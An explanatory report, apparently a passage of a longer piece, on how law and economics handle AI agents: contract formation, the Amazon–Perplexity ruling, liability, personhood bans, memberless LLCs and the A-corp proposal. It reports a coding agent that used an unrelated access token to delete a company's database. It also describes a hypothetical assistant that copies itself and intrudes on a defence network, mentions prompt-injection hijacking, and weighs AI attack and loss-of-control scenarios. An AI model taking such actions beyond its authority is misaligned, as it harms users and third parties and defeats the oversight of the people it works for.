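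### What would count for or against the argument

Observing whether owners can still change what happens to their property would be a more useful test of control than tracking the labour share. In Restrepo's model, people can prosper on income from compute even if they earn almost nothing from work.

| What to observe | For the argument | Against it |
|---|---|---|
| Competition between firms | Firms without human managers regularly take business from well-run firms that have them | Firms with people in charge keep their share, even where the law does not require human approval |
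| Owners' instructions | Owners cannot get a dividend or a change of strategy, or dare not ask for one | Owners ask and get what they want |
| Deliberate errors planted among agents' decisions | Reviewers miss more of them each year | Reviewers keep finding them as agents take on more work |
| Trial periods without agents | Staff can no longer run the organisation | Staff manage, perhaps more slowly |
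| Public policy | Benefits and political rights shrink as wage taxes become less important | Governments tax income from AI and share it widely |

So far there is little sign that firms without people are outcompeting firms with them. All 15 businesses that agents ran for Andon Labs in late 2026 lost money. Ball also argues that people who believed in the silent consensus five or ten years ago would have expected today's AI to cause much more unemployment than it has. This is evidence against a rapid loss of control, but weaker evidence against the long-run argument, which concerns AI that can replace people in nearly every role. Ball accepts that autonomous AI companies could prove him wrong by beating human competitors.

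Kulveit and colleagues' argument is hard to refute without a date. In early 2025, Mowshowitz quoted an estimate by the researcher davidad that an irrecoverable loss of control through economic competition or psychological influence could be one to five years away. That estimate will have been wrong if owners can still dismiss their agents and run their firms without them in 2030.

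## The law of property, contract and liability for agents

Owners can still dismiss their agents partly because an agent has no legal standing of its own. In the United States, an AI agent is not a legal person, so unlike a company, it cannot own property, owe a debt or go to court. Someone else owns whatever it buys and owes whatever it agrees to pay. The law is fairly clear about who that is for ordinary purchases, but much less clear about who pays when a purchase injures a stranger.

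### How software makes a contract

The main US rules come from the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a 1999 model law that predates language models. Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI* reports that every state except New York has adopted it. Its central rule, reproduced in the Massachusetts Legislature's *Section 14*, is that two parties' "electronic agents" can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" the agents' actions.

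A contract normally requires both sides to intend to make one, and software arguably has no intentions. UETA's drafters held that the intention comes from the people who program and use the software. They regarded an electronic agent as a tool, and the user of a tool is generally responsible for its results. If a shopper's AI assistant orders a $40 kettle, the shopper owns the kettle and owes the $40. The drafters had in mind programs that follow preset rules, but they foresaw software that could learn and left courts to adapt the definition of an electronic agent.

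Under federal law, which applies in New York as well, the software's action must also be legally attributable to the person it binds. This is easy to show when shoppers set up an assistant with their own card, but harder when a dishonest website has hijacked the assistant through a prompt injection. The shopper could argue that the order was the attacker's act, and the shop could reply that the shopper's own software placed it.

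### When the buyer's own software makes the mistake

UETA gives some protection to people who make mistakes. Someone who types 1,000 instead of 100 into a shop's automated checkout can cancel the order if the checkout gave no chance to correct the error. The buyer must report it promptly, return the goods and not have benefited from them. The shop cannot remove this right in its terms of sale.

UETA's rule applies only when a person makes an error in dealing with somebody else's software. If the buyer's own agent orders 1,000 kettles instead of 100, the ordinary law of mistake applies, which usually releases the buyer only if the seller had reason to know of the mistake or if enforcing the deal would be grossly unfair. A seller should suspect a mistake when a household orders 1,000 kettles, but would have no reason to suspect one when it orders a single noisy fan.

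Under another part of the Act, if a buyer and seller agree on a procedure for catching errors and only the buyer follows it, the buyer can cancel a mistaken order that the procedure would have caught. AP2's signed mandates might count as such a procedure. A shop that agreed to check them, skipped the check and sold something over the limit might then have to take it back. The rule still wouldn't help the buyer with the noisy fan, because the fan was within every limit.

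An AI agent may not be an "agent" in the legal sense, which means someone who agrees to act for another person and under that person's control. Mik (2026), in *A Warning on Agentic AI*, endorses the view of Deborah DeMott, who led the drafting of the standard US summary of agency law. DeMott considers agentic AI a tool that a developer creates and a user deploys, and not the legal agent of either. The distinction affects who bears the loss from a bad contract. A company can sometimes disown a contract that an employee had no authority to sign, and it may be able to recover its loss from the employee. A user whose AI tool makes a bad contract has weaker grounds for disowning it and cannot recover the loss from the tool.

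### Amazon's case against Perplexity

The most important ruling on shopping agents so far concerns their access to shops. The AI company Perplexity makes a browser called Comet, whose assistant can use a customer's Amazon account to find and buy products. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) reports Amazon's complaint that the assistant breached its terms by doing this without identifying itself as AI. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), Amazon warned Perplexity before Comet's release that it would not authorise such access, and Perplexity declined to add a label that would have let Amazon block the assistant.

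Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal anti-hacking law, and won a temporary order against it in March 2026. The Ninth Circuit cancelled that order on 4 August. Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) describes the Ninth Circuit as the first federal appeals court to consider how the law applies to AI agents. According to EMARKETER's *AI shopping agents may be harder to shut out of ecommerce sites*, the court reasoned that when users give Perplexity's assistant a task on Amazon, the users, not Perplexity, access Amazon's computers with its help.

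That reasoning treats the assistant as the user's tool, which helps Perplexity but may hurt its customers, because the user could be the one who breaks the anti-hacking law, as Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit* (2026) points out. Retail Insight Network's *US court overturns Amazon injunction Perplexity* notes that the court limited its decision to the facts before it and set no general rule on agents' liability. Comet's assistant depends on its user's directions, so a court could rule differently on an agent that shopped unsupervised for months. The case has gone back to the lower court, where Amazon could still win.

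### Who pays for the harm

These rules do not determine who compensates the victim when an agent causes an injury. PYMNTS's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026) described that question in June as "wide open" for consumers. Victims usually have to prove negligence, meaning that someone failed to take reasonable care.

Brinsa (2026), in *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi*, recounts that a coding agent at PocketOS, a small software company, ran into a login problem in April, found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete the storage volume that held the company's main database. A customer who suffered a loss could blame PocketOS, the maker of the coding tool or the developer of the model, and each might reply that it had been careful. Hawthorne, in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, asks whether negligence law is adequate if reasonable care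 cannot eliminate the risk. The main alternative is strict liability, which makes a party pay even if it took every reasonable precaution.

Brinsa also reports that Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, refuses to treat AI agents as independent actors. A company would therefore gain little by telling the commission that its agent had acted on its own. Brinsa predicts that the people who wrote the agent's instructions and granted its authority will be held responsible. Ferguson's position does not bind courts hearing private claims.

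### States that rule out AI personhood

Idaho (2022), North Dakota (2023), Utah (2024) and Tennessee (2026) have passed laws that deny AI legal personhood. AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026) counts 12 US states where legislators have introduced such bills. According to FastDemocracy's summary, Tennessee's law excludes AI, algorithms, software, hardware and "any type of machine" from the meaning of "person". Tennessee House Republicans' *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths* (2026) includes companies' appointment of AI chief executives among the reasons for the bill.

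Ohio's House Bill 469 would go further, declaring AI systems "nonsentient" and defining an AI system's owner as anyone who creates, controls, deploys or operates it. A developer and a customer could both own the same agent under that definition.

The four laws change little for now, because AI systems had no legal rights to lose. Their main effect, according to AI Frontiers, is to stop judges from recognising such rights in future. They do not address whether an AI system without legal personhood can run a company that has it.

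### Holding money with a key

An agent is not a legal person and cannot own money, but it can control money if it holds the key to a cryptocurrency wallet. *The Agent Economy* (Xu, 2026) explains that a bank asks for identity documents, but anyone or anything that can generate a pair of cryptographic keys can open a wallet. If the agent has the only copy of the key, only the agent can direct the money.

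The agent cannot sue a customer who refuses to pay. Xu's substitute for a court is a smart contract, a program on a blockchain that holds the payment and releases it when the agent proves it has done the work. This suits a calculation that a computer can verify, but not a delivery of heaters, because the program cannot check whether they arrived or are safe. A cryptographic key also gives the agent no legal title to land or cars, though an agent that seeks only data and computing power may not need either.

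Hoppe (2026), in *Are Contracts Made by AI Agents Legally Enforceable?*, argues that the problem with agents' wallets is that they let agents move money without becoming legally responsible. If an agent harms someone, a court can still give orders to those around it, such as the company that runs its server. Circle can also freeze USDC in a particular wallet. Both remedies depend on someone finding the right server or wallet in time.

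### A company with no human members

In 2015 the law professor Shawn Bayern argued that software could already control a company under US law. The method uses a limited liability company (LLC), a flexible type of business whose owners are called members:

1. A person forms an LLC and becomes its only member.
2. The person adopts internal rules that require the company to do whatever a particular piece of software decides.
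3. The person transfers money or property to the company.
4. The person resigns, which leaves the company with no members.

The company would then own the property and the software would direct the company, while no person would have a right to the profits. Unlike a wallet, the company could own a building or sue a customer. The choice of an LLC matters because Delaware requires the directors of an ordinary corporation to be human (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, *How to Count AIs*, 2026).

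Some lawyers doubt that this works. The uniform law on LLCs, which many states follow, dissolves a company that has had no members for 90 days. Bayern reads this as a default that the company's own rules can override. Matthew Scherer, a lawyer, replies that these statutes assume a company has members and that courts would not let a clever agreement defeat their purpose. In practice, after the last member leaves, nobody has an obvious right to complain if the software ignores the company's rules. Banks may also refuse to open an account for a company that cannot name a human owner.

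Lynn LoPucki, another law professor, thinks the method might work but wants governments to ban companies run by algorithms. LoPucki expects such companies to be useful mainly for crime and fears that they would register wherever the rules were weakest. The state laws on AI personhood do not clearly ban them, because the legal person would be the company rather than the software.

### The A-corp proposal

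Arbel and colleagues want AI systems to run companies too, but only companies with known human owners. They worry that a victim may be unable to find out which agent caused the harm. In their story, set in 2030, a householder asks an assistant to speed up the internet connection. The assistant makes 17 copies of itself, consults another company's model and sends cheap open-source agents to survey nearby routers. Three months later the FBI calls, because the household has been using a defence contractor's network. The agents that surveyed the routers no longer exist, and nobody admits to running the copy identified in the logs.

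Lawyers would first have to link a particular copy of an agent to a person, a link that Arbel and colleagues call "thin" identity. This is difficult because agents can copy themselves, pass work to other models and disappear when they finish. Their users may also prefer not to be traced.

Arbel and colleagues want to penalise agents as well as people, because no owner can supervise every decision. That requires "thick" identity, which groups AI systems by the goals they share. In their example of twins, Anna and Betty, punishment never deters Betty if Anna always takes the blame and Betty does not care about Anna. Similarly, a fine on one copy of an agent will not influence another copy unless what happens to the first matters to the second's goals.

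Their solution is the algorithmic corporation, or "A-corp", which could own property, make contracts and go to court in its own name. It would work as follows:

1. A person registers the A-corp, discloses who owns it and gives it some money.
2. An AI manager receives a master key that can sign for anything the A-corp does.
3. The manager gives other agents limited keys, such as one that allows purchases up to $100.
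4. Sellers and banks check each signature and its limits against a public registry.
5. Anyone with a complaint can sue the A-corp and trace its owner.

Everything with a valid signature would count as the A-corp's own act, so the A-corp could not blame one of its agents. Unlike ERC-8004, the registry would also link each entry to a human owner.

The argument for thick identity is more speculative. Agents need money and computing power for almost any goal, so a sensible AI manager would share the master key only with systems that had the same goals. A-corps that chose badly would waste their money and close. Those that survived would behave like single agents with assets to lose, and the threat of damages would give them a reason to obey the law.

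This depends on AI managers caring about the A-corp's money. Arbel and colleagues accept that a human owner could withdraw all of it and close the A-corp, but they suggest that owners of profitable A-corps might instead let their AI managers spend some of it on the managers' own goals, as a kind of salary. If owners refused, any money a court seized would be money the AI managers could never have counted on. AI Frontiers is sympathetic to the general idea but says much more research is needed on whether legal incentives would change an AI system's behaviour.

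Arbel and colleagues do not expect voluntary registration to be enough. Pedestrians cannot choose whether the vehicle that hits them has a well-funded A-corp, and criminals often prefer anonymous partners. Arbel and colleagues would eventually require agents to use A-corps for public dealings and businesses to check the agents' credentials.

### Whether A-corps would let AI accumulate wealth

Successful A-corps could come to control much of the economy. Arbel and colleagues reply that without A-corps, the profits from automation may go to the few companies that own the technology. Governments could tax A-corps and redistribute the money. Voters could also ban A-corps from critical sectors or allow them to grow only if they had good safety records.

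Under the proposal, people keep title, and an owner who can withdraw profits also keeps the benefit, but direction passes to the AI managers. The reply therefore answers concerns about inequality better than concerns about gradual disempowerment, because it assumes that voters will keep enough influence to tax and restrict A-corps after AI systems direct much of the economy.

### Salib and Goldstein's case for AI property rights

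In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), Salib and Goldstein go further and argue, mainly on grounds of human safety, that advanced AI systems should themselves be able to own property, make contracts and sue. They imagine that people and a powerful AI system have different goals, and that either side might try to disable the other first. The invented payoffs below illustrate the problem, with people's listed first and the AI system's second.

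| | AI system keeps the peace | AI system attacks |
|---|---|---|
| **People keep the peace** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **People attack** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and get 1 when they could have had 3. If peace also lets them trade, and trade is worth 2 more to each, then each side gets 5 from peace and would get only 4 by breaking it. The AI system needs property to have something to trade, and enforceable contracts so that people cannot take its work and refuse to pay.

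Trade makes peace possible but does not guarantee it. A side that expects an attack still does better by attacking, because its payoff is 1 instead of 0. For peace to be possible in this example, trade also has to be worth more than 1 to each side. An AI system that could make everything for itself, or take what it wanted at little risk, might gain less than that from trading with people.

According to AI Frontiers, current law may leave nobody to pay for harm that an agent causes on its own if no person was careless. An agent with property could pay from its own funds, just as companies pay fines even though they are not conscious.

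The same article gives several arguments against rights. A developer might escape liability by shifting it to an AI system with little money. A dangerous system could use property and contracts to gain power, although a very capable one might not need them. AI systems are easy to copy, so one company could create a huge number of legal persons. The Institute for Family Studies' *Artificial Intelligence and Theories of Personhood* (2026) notes that defendants in chatbot lawsuits already raise free-speech defences that come close to treating AI as a person.

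Making AI agents legal persons would not necessarily free their owners from liability. Katherine Forrest, a former federal judge, says in Straight Arrow News' *States rush to deny AI personhood amid growing fight* that one legal person can own another, and that liability sometimes passes up to the owner. For today's agents, strict liability for developers or users could compensate victims without giving software any rights. AI Frontiers accepts that current language models probably should not have legal personhood, and objects mainly to laws that rule it out permanently. Salib and Goldstein's safety argument is about future systems that people cannot reliably control, for which penalties on owners might not be enough.

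### One harmful purchase

Suppose a landlord tells an agent to buy ten electric heaters for up to $600. The agent spends the full $600 on heaters with no safety certificate, and one of them starts a fire that does $80,000 of damage to a neighbour's home. The seller has gone out of business and the manufacturer is untraceable. The table compares three ways the agent might have paid.

| | Landlord's card, current law | Wallet with no known owner, current law | A-corp that started with $5,000 |
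|---|---|---|---|
| Who bears the $600 cost | The landlord, unless the card issuer refunds it | Whoever funded the wallet | The A-corp |
| Who may owe the $80,000 | The landlord or the agent's provider, if careless | The same people, if anyone can identify them | The A-corp, and the landlord in some cases |
| What the neighbour can collect from | The savings, property and insurance of whoever is liable | Often nothing | The $4,400 left in the A-corp, and sometimes the landlord's own assets |
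| Who can stop the agent | The landlord, the provider or the card issuer | The server company or the token's issuer, if someone alerts them | The AI manager, the landlord by closing the A-corp, or a court by seizing its money |

Under current law, the neighbour has to show that the landlord or the provider was careless. If the landlord chose a reputable agent and gave it sensible instructions, the neighbour may get nothing. With an A-corp, the neighbour could point to the purchase itself. Buying heaters with no safety certificate was careless, and the A-corp would be responsible whichever of its agents bought them.

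The A-corp has only $4,400 left, so the neighbour would be $75,600 short. Arbel and colleagues would give owners limited liability, so the landlord would normally lose only what was in the A-corp. A court could still make the landlord pay for personal carelessness or for giving the A-corp too little money for its activities. The neighbour would therefore be better off than with an anonymous wallet, but could be worse off than under a rule that made landlords strictly liable for what their agents buy. A requirement to carry $100,000 of insurance would cover the shortfall. Arbel and colleagues do not propose one, although they are open to unlimited liability if limited liability works badly.

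A court that took the $4,400 would put this A-corp out of business, but copies of the same model could keep buying the same heaters for other landlords. Only the developer could fix the fault in every copy, and the developer might not be a party to the case.
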